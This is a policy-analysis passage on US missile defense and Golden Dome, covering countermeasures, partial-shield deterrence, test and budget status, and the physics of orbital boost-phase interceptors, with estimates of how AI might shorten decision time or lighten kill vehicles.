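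Some strategists would accept an imperfect defense. Advocates of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, think there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Most academic deterrence theorists reply that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would be devastating. Winter-Levy thinks how much damage a country would accept is a political question that depends on the leader and on what is at stake.

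He seems right, so the argument that a defense must be near-perfect is much weaker when the defense faces only a residual strike. A 90 percent effective defense would let through three of 30 warheads on average. Those could still kill millions, but a government already at war might take the risk. Even Moric accepts that a shield might be efficient at "mopping-up" a limited retaliation, but he thinks it unlikely that a first strike would destroy enough of the rival's weapons, or that the rival would do nothing while the shield was being built.

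### The rival chooses the countermeasure

Unlike civilian engineers, who usually work on a fixed problem, missile defense engineers face rivals who are trying to make their design fail. The American Physical Society notes that a major weapon takes a decade or more to develop and must then stay useful for at least another decade. Designers therefore have to guess what a rival will have 20 years ahead. Moric adds that the defender may not learn which countermeasure the rival has chosen until the attack is under way.

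This problem would remain at any level of intelligence, to the extent that the rival can keep its choice secret. But outsiders know little about how good real countermeasures are. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the shortage of comprehensive histories of the subject to classification. Skeptics have strong grounds for their claims about what a rival could do, but less public evidence about what Russia or China has built or how well it would work.

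Pimpale replies that the leading country's AI would keep ahead of the rival's countermeasures. This is plausible for software, since a better program for recognizing warheads could presumably be installed in interceptors already in their silos, but a new sensor or rocket motor would still have to be manufactured.

In Pimpale's scenario, the country with the shield also has the advantage of deciding when the war starts. It could strike just after upgrading the shield, before the rival had responded. The rival would still choose when to fire its surviving missiles, and it could have loaded them with decoys years earlier. A first strike would therefore do more to disrupt the rival's coordination than to remove its countermeasures.

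### Simple countermeasures can defeat complex defenses

Soviet scientists planned what they called an "asymmetric response" to the Strategic Defense Initiative. As Stein and colleagues describe it, the Soviet Union would develop weapons to destroy parts of the American missile defense while expanding and modifying its own missile force to get past the rest. Senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said China would do the same.

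Some of these measures are crude. A rival could build cheap, unarmed missiles with rudimentary guidance to use up interceptors. In peacetime, it could fire rockets whose exhaust resembles an ICBM's, hoping that a highly automated defense would waste interceptors on them. It could also fire from a field of silos first, so that the defense would use up the interceptors passing overhead. Mobile launchers farther along the same orbital track could then fire through the gap. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a constellation with several orbital tracks could counter this last tactic.

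A rival could also attack the satellites. In 1990, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the idea for Brilliant Pebbles was developed, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Pebbles. However, Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

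Physics does not consistently favor either side. A satellite in low orbit follows a predictable path, which makes it easier to attack. The lack of air in space helps the rival's balloons pass for warheads, but a balloon has to be light to be cheap, and a defender able to push it can tell that it is light from how it moves. Other decoys work only because today's sensors and software are not good enough to recognize them, and AI might change that.

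This objection does not depend on the rival having good AI, so it is more robust than the claim that countermeasures will always keep pace. North Korea has no serious AI industry, but in February 2026 it announced plans for "special assets" to attack satellites. Stein and colleagues suspect that these could include a rocket with a nuclear warhead, which would not need to hit its target directly.

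Pimpale expects a country retaliating after a first strike to have few anti-satellite weapons left and little ability to coordinate them. That would rule out elaborate timing, but a single missile could still release balloons. Some anti-satellite weapons might also survive. In 2019, Russia's defense minister said that lasers designed to dazzle satellites were in service with at least five mobile missile divisions, so some of the launchers most likely to survive might have a laser nearby.

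### Trusting a shield that has never faced a nuclear attack

Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it without being able to test the system first. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2025) point out in *Golden Dome* that nobody has demonstrated even one intercept under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack, so a missile shield would require the same kind of trust.

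AI may add to the uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) explains that an algorithm that detects nuclear attacks has to train on simulated data, because there is no large collection of data from real attacks. Horowitz is writing about early warning, but software that picks out warheads would have a similar problem. More capable AI could produce better simulations and suggest more revealing tests, but some doubt would remain at any level of intelligence because AI could not rehearse the whole war.

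But doubt might not restrain a leader. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but this is a single case. Horowitz warns that people often overrate a technology early in its life and become less likely to catch its errors. A leader who did this might trust a shield that did not work. Pimpale thinks an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might be more willing to absorb losses. He also suggests that the leading country could reveal its advantage and persuade its rival to give in without a fight. The rival would then face doubts too, because its belief that enough of its missiles would get through would also be untested.

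A first strike would leave fewer warheads for the leader's shield to stop, but it would not remove the leader's problem. Nobody could rehearse the first strike either, so the leader could only estimate how many warheads would survive it.

### AI could help the rival too

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI could help those who hide weapons as much as those who look for them. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, radar return and heat of real equipment. Advanced AI might insert false images into a satellite feed, or direct underwater drones that behave like missile submarines. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, summarizes Geist's version of the argument, in which AI becomes a "fog of war machine" and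 so helps preserve deterrence.

Most of these examples concern hiding weapons before launch, but the same methods could apply to missiles in flight. A rival might use AI to design decoys based on what it knows about the defender's sensors, or to plan test flights that mislead the defender's software.

This argument depends more on the rival's own abilities than the argument from simple countermeasures does. China has the AI to attempt it, but Pimpale expects Russia's military to rely on open models several years behind the best, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a leader that moves decades or more ahead in technology. A rival that far behind might not fool the defender for long. But it would still know which of its missiles and warheads were real, and it might only need to make the defender unsure. It could also turn to weapons that avoid missile defenses, such as nuclear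 torpedoes.

According to the Modern War Institute article, decisive leads in this contest are likely to be brief and hard to recognize at the time. A government could have one for a few months without knowing it, or go to war without realizing that its lead had ended.

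## The case for a partial shield

Pimpale and his critics disagree about whether a shield could stop what remained of a major power's arsenal after a first strike. Many supporters of missile defense do not think a shield has to be nearly perfect to be worth having. They want the United States to build more defenses now, mostly with technology that already exists. This view is close to current American policy, and it would leave much less for AI to achieve.

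### How stopping some missiles could deter an attack

Suppose China is losing a conventional war with the United States. It fires a few conventional or low-yield nuclear weapons at targets on American soil, hoping to do enough damage to make Washington give in but not enough to provoke an overwhelming response. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, calls this a "lower-escalation pathway". He concedes that nobody has tried it but considers the logic sound.

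A partial defense spoils this plan by making the result of a small attack hard to predict. Say that China wants to destroy one air base, and that the defense has a 70 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. A single warhead would get through only 30 percent of the time. To be at least 90 percent sure of hitting the base, China would have to fire seven:

1 − 0.7⁷ = about 92 percent

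An attack with seven missiles looks much less limited than an attack with one, and the American president would have to decide how to respond while all seven were still in flight. China would therefore have to choose between a small attack that would probably fail and a larger one that might provoke the retaliation it hoped to avoid.

In *Defending America*, David Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues in general terms that a stronger defense would complicate any aggressor's planning and make threats of limited nuclear strikes less useful. General Michael Guetlein (2026), the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, relied on the same idea when he told a Senate subcommittee that each new capability increases doubt in the minds of possible attackers. On this view, a defense can deter an attacker who is unsure how well it works.

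The argument is convincing for small attacks on defended targets, but an attacker could choose an undefended one. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts that no system can protect the whole country all the time. He expects the government to rank the most important places and protect those best, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion*. A foreign government that only wanted to frighten Americans could attack somewhere lower on the list, though it would give up the military benefit of destroying a more important target.

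Karako also points to a threat for which a leaky defense is useful. In the past, only nuclear weapons could reach the United States from another continent, and using them would have invited a nuclear reply. Accurate conventional weapons could now damage important sites without necessarily inviting a nuclear reply. Each conventional warhead that gets through does limited harm, so stopping most of them counts as success, as it did for Israel in April 2024.

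Accidental launches are another good case for a partial shield. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told a House subcommittee that Golden Dome would defend against accidental and unauthorized launches, as well as attacks by rogue states, attacks on the country's leaders and attempts at coercion. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, because no government has decided to attack. If one missile were launched by mistake, a 70 percent chance of stopping it would be far better than no chance.

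Berkowitz (2026) adds that each layer of a defense can be less effective if there are several. If three layers each stopped half of the warheads that reached them, only one warhead in eight would get through. This calculation again assumes that the layers fail independently. Golden Dome's layers would share sensors and command software, so a fault in either could weaken all of them.

Supporters also want a shield in case deterrence fails. Trachtenberg thinks it could fail by design, accident or miscalculation, and he considers saving the lives that a defense could protect a moral matter. The benefit shrinks as the attack grows, since a hundred interceptors that never missed could stop all of a 30-warhead attack but only a tenth of a 1,000-warhead one. In 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended defenses that could deter and defeat "coercive attacks by Russia and China",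 which is a much smaller task than defending against everything those countries could launch.

### The fear of a first strike

The main objection is that a rival might see a partial shield as preparation for a first strike. A shield too small to stop a full attack could still stop the few weapons that survived a surprise attack. Take again a country with 300 warheads that would lose 270 of them if the United States struck first, and suppose that an American shield could stop 30. The number of warheads that would reach the United States depends on who fires first:

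| | The rival fires first | The United States fires first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 300 | 30 |
| A shield that stops 30 warheads | 270 | 0 |

The shield makes little difference to a first strike by the rival, but it eliminates the rival's retaliation. This would give the rival a reason to fire early in a crisis if it expected an American attack, and to build more missiles or keep more of them ready to launch at short notice in peacetime. Even if American leaders had no intention of striking first, the rival could not be sure of that, and their intentions could change faster than the rival could adapt its arsenal.

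Trachtenberg dismisses this fear as a leftover from the Cold War, when American policymakers avoided anything that seemed to undermine the Soviet deterrent. He also denies that better defenses inevitably lead rivals to build more missiles. Contrary to Peters's view, the success of missile defenses in Ukraine and the Middle East has not proved the critics wrong. Those defenses stopped many conventional missiles, but they did not threaten any country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Peters himself writes that the attackers had to adjust their strategy and make costly changes to their weapons, which is roughly what critics expect Russia and China to do.

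Berkowitz argues more convincingly that a shield would make an adversary less likely to strike first because it would protect American retaliatory forces as well as cities. This is a good reply if the adversary might attack for gain, but it does not help much if the adversary fears being attacked. A shield can weaken the first motive while strengthening the second. With the shield in place, the adversary in the table achieves a little less by firing first and nothing by waiting.

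What the shield protects also matters. A small defense around Washington would mainly help the president survive to order retaliation, much as Safeguard would have helped some Minuteman missiles survive. It would give the United States less protection from retaliation after a first strike than a defense of the whole country would. The Obama administration tried to reassure Russia and China in 2010 by saying that its defenses could not cope with a large attack from either and were not intended to affect the strategic balance. The current administration cannot easily say the same, because its policy is to defend against both countries.

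Even a sincere promise to aim the shield only at North Korea might not reassure Russia or China. Trachtenberg notes that defenses built to stop more sophisticated North Korean missiles may also have some ability to stop Russian or Chinese ones. He worries that American companies will hesitate to build them if the law calls for relying on deterrence against major powers. But the same overlap could lead planners in Moscow or Beijing to judge the shield by what it can do and ignore its stated purpose.

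The fear would be more reasonable if AI helped the United States find mobile launchers and submarines, because even an unimproved shield would then have fewer surviving weapons to stop.

### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

President Trump ordered the shield on 27 January 2025, under the name "Iron Dome for America". The order called for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, from major powers as well as rogue states. Officials now describe a narrower plan. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the program was giving priority to defense against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" attacks, meaning surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls his statement the first public explanation of how the Pentagon would carry out the order.

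The first phase will connect existing sensors and weapons by 2028. The second, with a target date of 2035, will depend on newer technology, including directed energy weapons. At a conference in December 2025, Guetlein warned that the 2028 version "will not be the final capability" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge*). Defense One (2026) quotes Seth Moulton, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the program, as saying that the reality does not match the "impenetrable shield" that Trump promised.

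Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put the cost of a system that would fulfill the whole order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says that outside estimates misunderstand his design. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the design.

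Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through the same procedure and just $398 million through the regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that Golden Dome would stop if Congress did not provide the money. But DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in mid-November that work was continuing under contracts already signed. That same week, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion through the regular budget and asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law.

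### The tests so far

Golden Dome had completed two large tests by August 2026. Guetlein said the first, in the fall of 2025, scored a "bullseye hit", but he would not describe it, so the public does not know what the target was. The second, in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, tested weapons that included directed energy against drones and cruise missiles. Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that an autonomous system found and destroyed every threat.

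The June test mattered mainly for software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said both tests were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials have not described any ICBM, warhead in space or decoy among the June targets. Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere and fly much more slowly than ICBM warheads, so shooting them down provides almost no evidence about whether a kill vehicle could pick out a warhead among balloons.

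Guetlein compared the June test favorably with Flight Test Ground-11, an earlier test in which the Missile Defense Agency fired two ground-based interceptors at an ICBM target. He called the June test the most complex integrated missile defense test the country had carried out, and the agency organized it in under six months. The earlier test is better evidence about defense against ICBMs, though the June test may well have been harder to coordinate. Albon (2026) reported in *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* that the Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee the June test. A separate body leads the validation work in coordination with that office. Guetlein said that the June test covered only a fraction of what Golden Dome must do by 2028, and he plans a more complex test in 2027.

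The Pentagon is testing its new orbital interceptors separately. Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion in a contest with four stages, called gates. The companies pay for much of the work themselves and win prizes as they pass each gate. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reported in August that all twelve appeared to have passed Gate 1, which covered designs and tests of components. In ground tests, some companies sent sensor data to an interceptor and others demonstrated propulsion, but none had to hit a target.

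Flights will begin in 2027. Executives at Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman told reporters they expected to demonstrate their technology in orbit by the end of that year (Aerospace America, 2026). For Gate 2, each company has to launch an interceptor to a chosen location in space, which is much less demanding than hitting a missile. The Space Force will pay $126 million to every team that succeeds and an extra $40 million to the first. Gate 3 requires proof that the interceptor works in space, and Gate 4 requires proof that it works with the rest of Golden Dome.

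The contest's plan schedules the first actual intercept for June 2029, but the Space Force talks of demonstrating an "initial capability" in orbit in 2028. Unless the schedule changes, that demonstration would happen before any of these interceptors had destroyed a missile. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) gives 2030 as the earliest date for buying the interceptors.

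The government may never buy orbital interceptors for the boost phase. Guetlein told the House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Pentagon would not produce them unless they proved affordable and practical to build in large numbers. Aviation Week noted a change in tone, since orbital interceptors had been an essential part of the original plan. Guetlein said the program had other options, and the Space Force has asked companies for ideas for an interceptor that would hit missiles in midcourse.

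The ground-based layer has also had delays. Lockheed Martin is developing the Next Generation Interceptor to strengthen the defenses in Alaska and California. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported in August that the interceptor had passed two important tests, after motor problems had set the program back by 18 months.

### What AI does in Golden Dome

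Officials mostly describe AI as part of the software that would run the shield. Berkowitz describes an "artificial intelligence-enabled" system for battle management, which means combining reports from many sensors and deciding which weapon should fire at which target. Guetlein's office has set up ApexR, a data system that gathers information from sensors and uses AI to interpret it. Nine companies are developing the command network, which Guetlein has called the program's "secret sauce". Hegseth described the system in the June test as autonomous, but militaries had weapons that could fire automatically long before modern AI, so his description alone is little evidence of how it worked.

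Better battle management could be quite valuable to a small shield, because it would waste fewer interceptors. At the 56 percent success rate of scripted tests, firing four ground-based interceptors at every warhead gives a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but all 44 are gone after 11 warheads. If the operators could instead fire two, check the result and fire two more only when both had missed, they would use an average of 2.4 per warhead:

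2 + (2 × 0.44²) = about 2.4

The same 44 interceptors would then be enough for about 18 warheads, with the same chance of stopping each one. This would require enough time for the second pair to reach the target, and sensors that could quickly confirm whether the first pair had hit it. It would not help if the first pair had chased a decoy, but it would be a real improvement even without a cheaper interceptor.

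Pimpale expects AI to make the hardware cheaper, but Golden Dome's officials have not made that part of their public case. Guetlein did not mention AI in his written testimony to the Senate, where he said that the necessary technology already exists and described the program as primarily an organizational challenge. But he calls it untenable in the long run to use multimillion-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper missiles. To reduce the cost of each intercept, he first proposes investing heavily in new technology. He also counts on competition, new suppliers, prizes and designs that let the Pentagon replace one part of the system without rebuilding the rest.

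The first phase of Golden Dome consists mostly of connecting existing weapons, so it will be a poor test of whether AI-driven research can make missile defense affordable. The orbital interceptors will be a better test because Guetlein has made their production depend on price, and any savings from AI-assisted engineering could determine whether the Pentagon builds them.

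## Boost-phase interception: time, distance and the number of satellites

The cost of orbital interceptors will depend largely on how many the defense needs and how much each one weighs. Both follow from how little time the defender has after a missile takes off.

### Why hit a missile early

A missile whose engines are still burning has not yet released its decoys, so an interceptor that hits it then does not have to tell them apart from the warhead. This is the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit.

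The target is still hard to hit. Its exhaust plume shows only roughly where the missile is, so the kill vehicle has to find the much dimmer body near the plume, probably with a laser rangefinder. The missile is also accelerating and may swerve, so the kill vehicle needs thrusters that can push it sideways at 15 g (fifteen times the acceleration of gravity) in the last ten seconds.

A hit would probably stop the motors but leave the warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target and might explode where it landed, which for a North Korean missile could be China, Russia, Canada or a less populated part of the United States. How far it travelled would depend on when the motors stopped. If the defender hit a missile with a range of 10,000 km four seconds before its motors were due to burn out, the warhead would still travel about 8,000 km, far enough to reach the northwestern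 United States from North Korea. Protecting Alaska would require a hit about 12 seconds before burnout.

Interceptors on ships and drones off the Korean coast might be fast enough to reach North Korea's older Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuel ICBM that burns for 289 seconds. The newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds. The American Physical Society calculated that an interceptor would have to hit the Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of the missile's launch to protect Boston. If the missile took off from the north of the country, even a 5 km/s interceptor fired at the first opportunity could not reach it in time from any safe position at sea or in the air. The remaining option is to put interceptors in orbit, as it is against missiles deep inside Russia or China.

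### One hundred seconds of flight

In *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), the MIT physicist David Wright calculates how much time an orbital interceptor would have. He considers a solid-fuel ICBM that burns for 180 seconds, about as long as current American and Russian ones.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | Satellites reliably detect the missile, at an altitude of about 7 km |
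| 45 | The defender has a firing solution: a usable estimate of where an interceptor could meet the missile |
| 75 | The defender fires, after 30 seconds of decision time |
| 175 | Last useful moment for a hit |
| 180 | The missile's motors burn out |

Detection takes 30 seconds, mainly because clouds can hide the missile until it has climbed above them. Tracking takes the next 15 seconds. The defender could fire at that point but would know very little about the target, which covers less than 10 km in height and distance in that time. The defender uses the decision time that follows to check that the missile is an ICBM and not a decoy rocket or something harmless, identify its type, and make sure the defense is working properly. By 75 seconds the missile has traveled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which confirms that it uses solid fuel and makes the rest of its path easier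 to predict.

An interceptor fired at 75 seconds has to arrive by 175 seconds, so it has 100 seconds to fly. With no decision time, it would have 130.

### How distance becomes weight

Wright places 2,000 satellites 300 km above the Earth, in 20 orbits that pass near the poles. Each orbit holds 100 satellites spaced about 420 km apart. The constellation is meant to cover every launch site north of 25 degrees latitude, which includes nearly all of China and Iran. Neighboring orbits are 950 km apart at 25 degrees, so each interceptor must be able to reach about 500 km horizontally from its satellite to leave no gaps. The missile burns out 100 km below the satellites, so the longest trip is about 510 km.

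The interceptor already has its orbital speed, but that only carries it along its orbit. Its own booster has to supply the velocity change that takes it anywhere else. Wright assumes that the booster accelerates at 15 g, or 0.147 km/s every second, until it reaches its final speed, and then coasts:

distance = speed × time × (1 − speed ÷ (2 × acceleration × time))

6.6 × 100 × (1 − 6.6 ÷ (2 × 0.147 × 100)) = about 510 km

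So the booster has to provide 6.6 km/s. The rocket equation gives the propellant this takes:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(velocity change ÷ exhaust speed)

The exhaust of a solid-fuel booster leaves at an effective 2.75 km/s. Each additional 2.75 km/s of booster speed multiplies the starting mass by at least e, about 2.72, because the rocket must carry propellant to accelerate the propellant it will burn later. The casings that hold the propellant raise the factor further.

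The calculation starts with the kill vehicle. Without propellant or tanks, it weighs about 30 kg. It needs another 2.5 km/s of its own for steering into the missile, and the propellant and tanks for that bring it to 95 kg. The booster has two stages, each providing 3.3 km/s. Once Wright has allowed for casings, each stage multiplies the mass it has to push by about 4.3:

95 kg × 4.32 × 4.32 = about 1,775 kg

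In orbit, the interceptor also needs a "lifejacket", which shields and powers it and stays behind when it fires. Wright adds 40 percent to the mass for this, which he considers generous to the defender. The complete satellite weighs 2,490 kg, or 83 kg for every kilogram of the unfueled kill vehicle.

Small increases in the distance an interceptor must travel sharply increase the speed it needs and the mass of its satellite. If the same 2,000 satellites flew in groups of five, to provide more shots at any one place, the groups would be farther apart and each interceptor would have to travel up to 955 km. An interceptor that accelerated at 15 g for the whole 100 seconds would cover only 735 km. With no decision time, an interceptor could cover the distance, but it would need a speed of 9.9 km/s and a satellite of nearly 20 tonnes.

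### Brilliant Swarms

Wright made these calculations to assess Brilliant Swarms, a constellation of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each, which the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced in March 2025. The firm said the satellites would serve as both sensors and interceptors, able to hit missiles from the boost phase into midcourse. In Wright's calculations, the fueled kill vehicle alone, without a booster or lifejacket, weighs more than the heaviest of these satellites.

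Wright also considered a 240 kg satellite, three times as heavy as the largest one proposed. Its booster could provide 1.45 km/s, enough to travel 180 km if it fired with no decision time. In the evenly spaced constellation, such satellites would cover 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Wright argues that partial coverage amounts to no coverage, since any country able to build an ICBM can also track satellites and launch through the gaps. That seems right for a planned attack but is less convincing for an accidental launch, which would have roughly a one in four chance of passing within reach of an interceptor.

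Booz Allen also hoped to use what it calls the ascent phase, the short period after burnout in which a missile releases its warheads and decoys. Thirty extra seconds would cut the mass of each of Wright's evenly spaced satellites from 2,490 to 745 kg. But a 2011 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the dozen missiles it examined could release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. Russia's Yars-M reportedly carries a separate small motor for each warhead, so the warheads don't have to be released one after another from a shared carrier. And after burnout the warheads are already moving fast enough to reach the United States, so a hit on the carrier might spoil their aim but wouldn't stop them from arriving.

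### The absentee ratio

In the places with the worst coverage, Wright's 2,000 satellites could put only one interceptor within reach of a missile. The rest would be over oceans or other countries. Missile defense analysts measure this with the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors in orbit divided by the number within reach of a given launch.

Geometry gives a rough value. Satellites 300 km up are spread over a sphere with a radius of about 6,670 km, and each covers a circle whose radius is its reach:

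absentee ratio = (4π × 6,670²) ÷ (π × reach²) = (13,340 ÷ reach)²

A reach of 500 km gives a ratio of about 710, and a reach of 250 km gives about 2,850, so halving the reach quadruples the number of satellites needed. These are averages, so a defender who wants to be sure of having an interceptor in place needs more. With a ratio of 710, Wright's constellation would have nearly three interceptors within reach of an average point, but coverage is thinner at lower latitudes, where orbits that meet near the poles are far apart.

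The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors it would take to have at least one available for every North Korean missile at all times:

| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid fuel makes such a difference because it leaves the interceptor much less time. Against a solid-fuel Hwasong-18, the interceptor has 120 seconds if no time is spent deciding whether to fire, and 90 seconds if the decision takes the full 30. The society assumed an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g to 4 km/s. By Wright's distance formula, that interceptor would travel about 400 km in 120 seconds but only 280 km in 90. The area it could cover would shrink by just over half, so the number of satellites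 needed would more than double.

Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if no interceptor fails and North Korea uses no countermeasures except launching its missiles together. They also don't cover defending Alaska and the most northerly US cities, which would require hitting the missiles 10 to 20 seconds sooner.

The society's constellation would need 3,600 satellites of about 600 kg each, or around 2,200 tonnes in total. Wright's appears to do the same job with 2,000 satellites, but they would weigh 2,490 kg each, or nearly 5,000 tonnes in total. The comparison is inexact because the two constellations cover different latitudes and the society assumes a lighter interceptor, but it shows that Wright's satellites are heavy partly because there are so few of them. A defender can choose many light satellites or fewer heavy ones, and the society's 2003 study of boost-phase defense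 found that the total weight was lowest with interceptors of about 4 km/s.

That study and one by the National Academies in 2012 were long the standard references on the subject. Both considered a single liquid-fuel missile that burned for 240 seconds. Wright's *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* (2018) still gave the usual requirement as hundreds of interceptors for thin coverage of North Korea and a thousand or more for larger regions. Since the two studies, electronics have become lighter and launches cheaper. But North Korea has acquired a faster-burning missile, and it has, or could soon have, ten or more ICBMs to fire at once.

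### Larger attacks

For China and Russia, Stein and colleagues adapted a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 in support of Brilliant Pebbles. The model multiplies the interceptor's speed by the time available to get its reach, then calculates the absentee ratio. It also accounts for the number of missiles, the most northerly launch site and the size of the launch area. Missiles spread over a wide area are easier to stop because interceptors in more places can reach some of them.

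Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds for stopping the Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads. Using the specifications of a space rocket based on the SS-18, Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's motors burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. The rest of the 600 seconds was for releasing warheads. An interceptor that arrived at 595 seconds would reach the missile after it had released nine of the ten.

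They applied the model to the Chinese silo field near Hami, which has 110 silos within about 25 km of its center, and assumed that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. The United States would need at least several thousand satellites if its interceptors were very fast and fired very early, and tens of thousands under less generous assumptions. Firing two interceptors at each missile would double the number. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation, has about 10,500 satellites. Satellites this low last only about five years before they fail or fall out of orbit, so a constellation of 16,000 would need about 3,200 replacements a year.

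Published estimates differ widely, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about time and about how much certainty the defender wants. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) reports two of them. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that 1,900 interceptors would put an average of two within reach of every point on Earth, for use against a single missile. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that 7,800 would be needed against ten ICBMs launched almost together, about half of the American Physical Society's lowest figure for ten Hwasong-18s. Stein and colleagues think the budget office assumed that interceptors would fire only about 15 seconds after a missile's launch, 30 seconds sooner than the society considers possible. That would explain much of the difference between the budget office's estimate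 and the society's.

### The seconds and kilograms AI could save

AI could help most directly by shortening the decision time. Without the 30 seconds allowed for a decision, Wright's interceptor would have 130 seconds to travel 510 km. It would need a speed of 4.4 km/s instead of 6.6, and the satellite's weight would fall by about two-thirds, from 2,490 to 855 kg, without any improvement in the hardware. The new weight is below the 1,000 kg that Pimpale allows for each interceptor in his scenario. The defender could instead use the extra time to reduce the number of satellites, which falls from 3,600 to 1,600 in the American Physical Society's estimate for a single Hwasong-18. But the same 30 seconds can't provide both savings in full.

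Some of those 30 seconds look easy to save, because software could presumably compare a missile with every known type, and check the defense for faults, much faster than a team of officers could. The society says that machine learning and better sensors might add time, though it calls the improvement "as-yet-unquantified". Thirty seconds is too short to consult a president, so people would have to set the rules for firing in advance whether or not AI applied them.

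The remaining seconds are harder to save because the defender spends them waiting for events, such as the first stage burning out, that software cannot observe before they happen. Stein and colleagues warn that a defense with almost no decision time might shoot at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. This would be a far smaller mistake than launching a nuclear weapon in error, so governments might accept more automation with interceptors than with nuclear weapons. But destroying a Russian or Chinese space rocket during a crisis could be dangerous, and every wasted shot would leave a gap in the constellation.

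Booz Allen's presenters suggested that "advanced tracking" with AI would let their interceptors fire very early. Wright replies that firing less than about 45 seconds after the missile's launch would be counterproductive even if it were possible, as the National Academies also found in 2012. The interceptor would head toward a poorly known meeting point and need more propellant to correct its course later.

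His formulas show how easily the advantage of firing early disappears. An interceptor fired at 30 seconds, the moment of detection, would have 145 seconds of flight and need only 3.9 km/s, which would reduce the satellite's weight from 855 kg to about 680 kg. But if the poorer aim of an early shot meant that the kill vehicle needed 3 km/s for steering instead of 2.5 km/s, its fueled weight would rise from 95 kg to about 126 kg and the satellite's to about 900 kg, more than the original 855 kg.

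An AI system trained on a rival's earlier launches might make a good guess at a missile's path from very little data, which could make it worthwhile to fire a few seconds earlier. A rival that knew this could program its missiles to start in one direction and turn later, though this would reduce their range.

Lighter kill vehicles would help too, and designing them is the kind of engineering that Pimpale expects AI to make cheaper. Each kilogram saved on the unfueled kill vehicle takes 83 kg off Wright's satellite, or about 28 kg if there is no decision time. The thruster system makes up nearly half of the unfueled vehicle's 30 kg. The lightest suitable thruster that Wright could find on the market produces 7,000 newtons of force, but the kill vehicle needs only about 4,400, so a thruster designed for the job could probably be lighter. Leaving out the infrared sensors for finding cold objects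 in midcourse would save about 3 kg more, but the interceptor would then work only during boost.

Better steering software might also reduce the propellant needed. If a kill vehicle needed only 2 km/s of velocity change for steering, its fueled weight would fall from 95 to about 74 kg, and the satellite's from 2,490 to about 1,930 kg. Wright doubts that designers can cut this much without making the kill vehicle miss more often. The National Academies considered a 2 km/s version, but for a system that could try again in midcourse.

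A 20 kg kill vehicle fired with no decision time would need a satellite of about 570 kg, less than a quarter of Wright's original figure. This reduction would require no new physics. But the system would still need 2,000 satellites, and in many places it would still have only one shot.

### Missiles that burn out sooner

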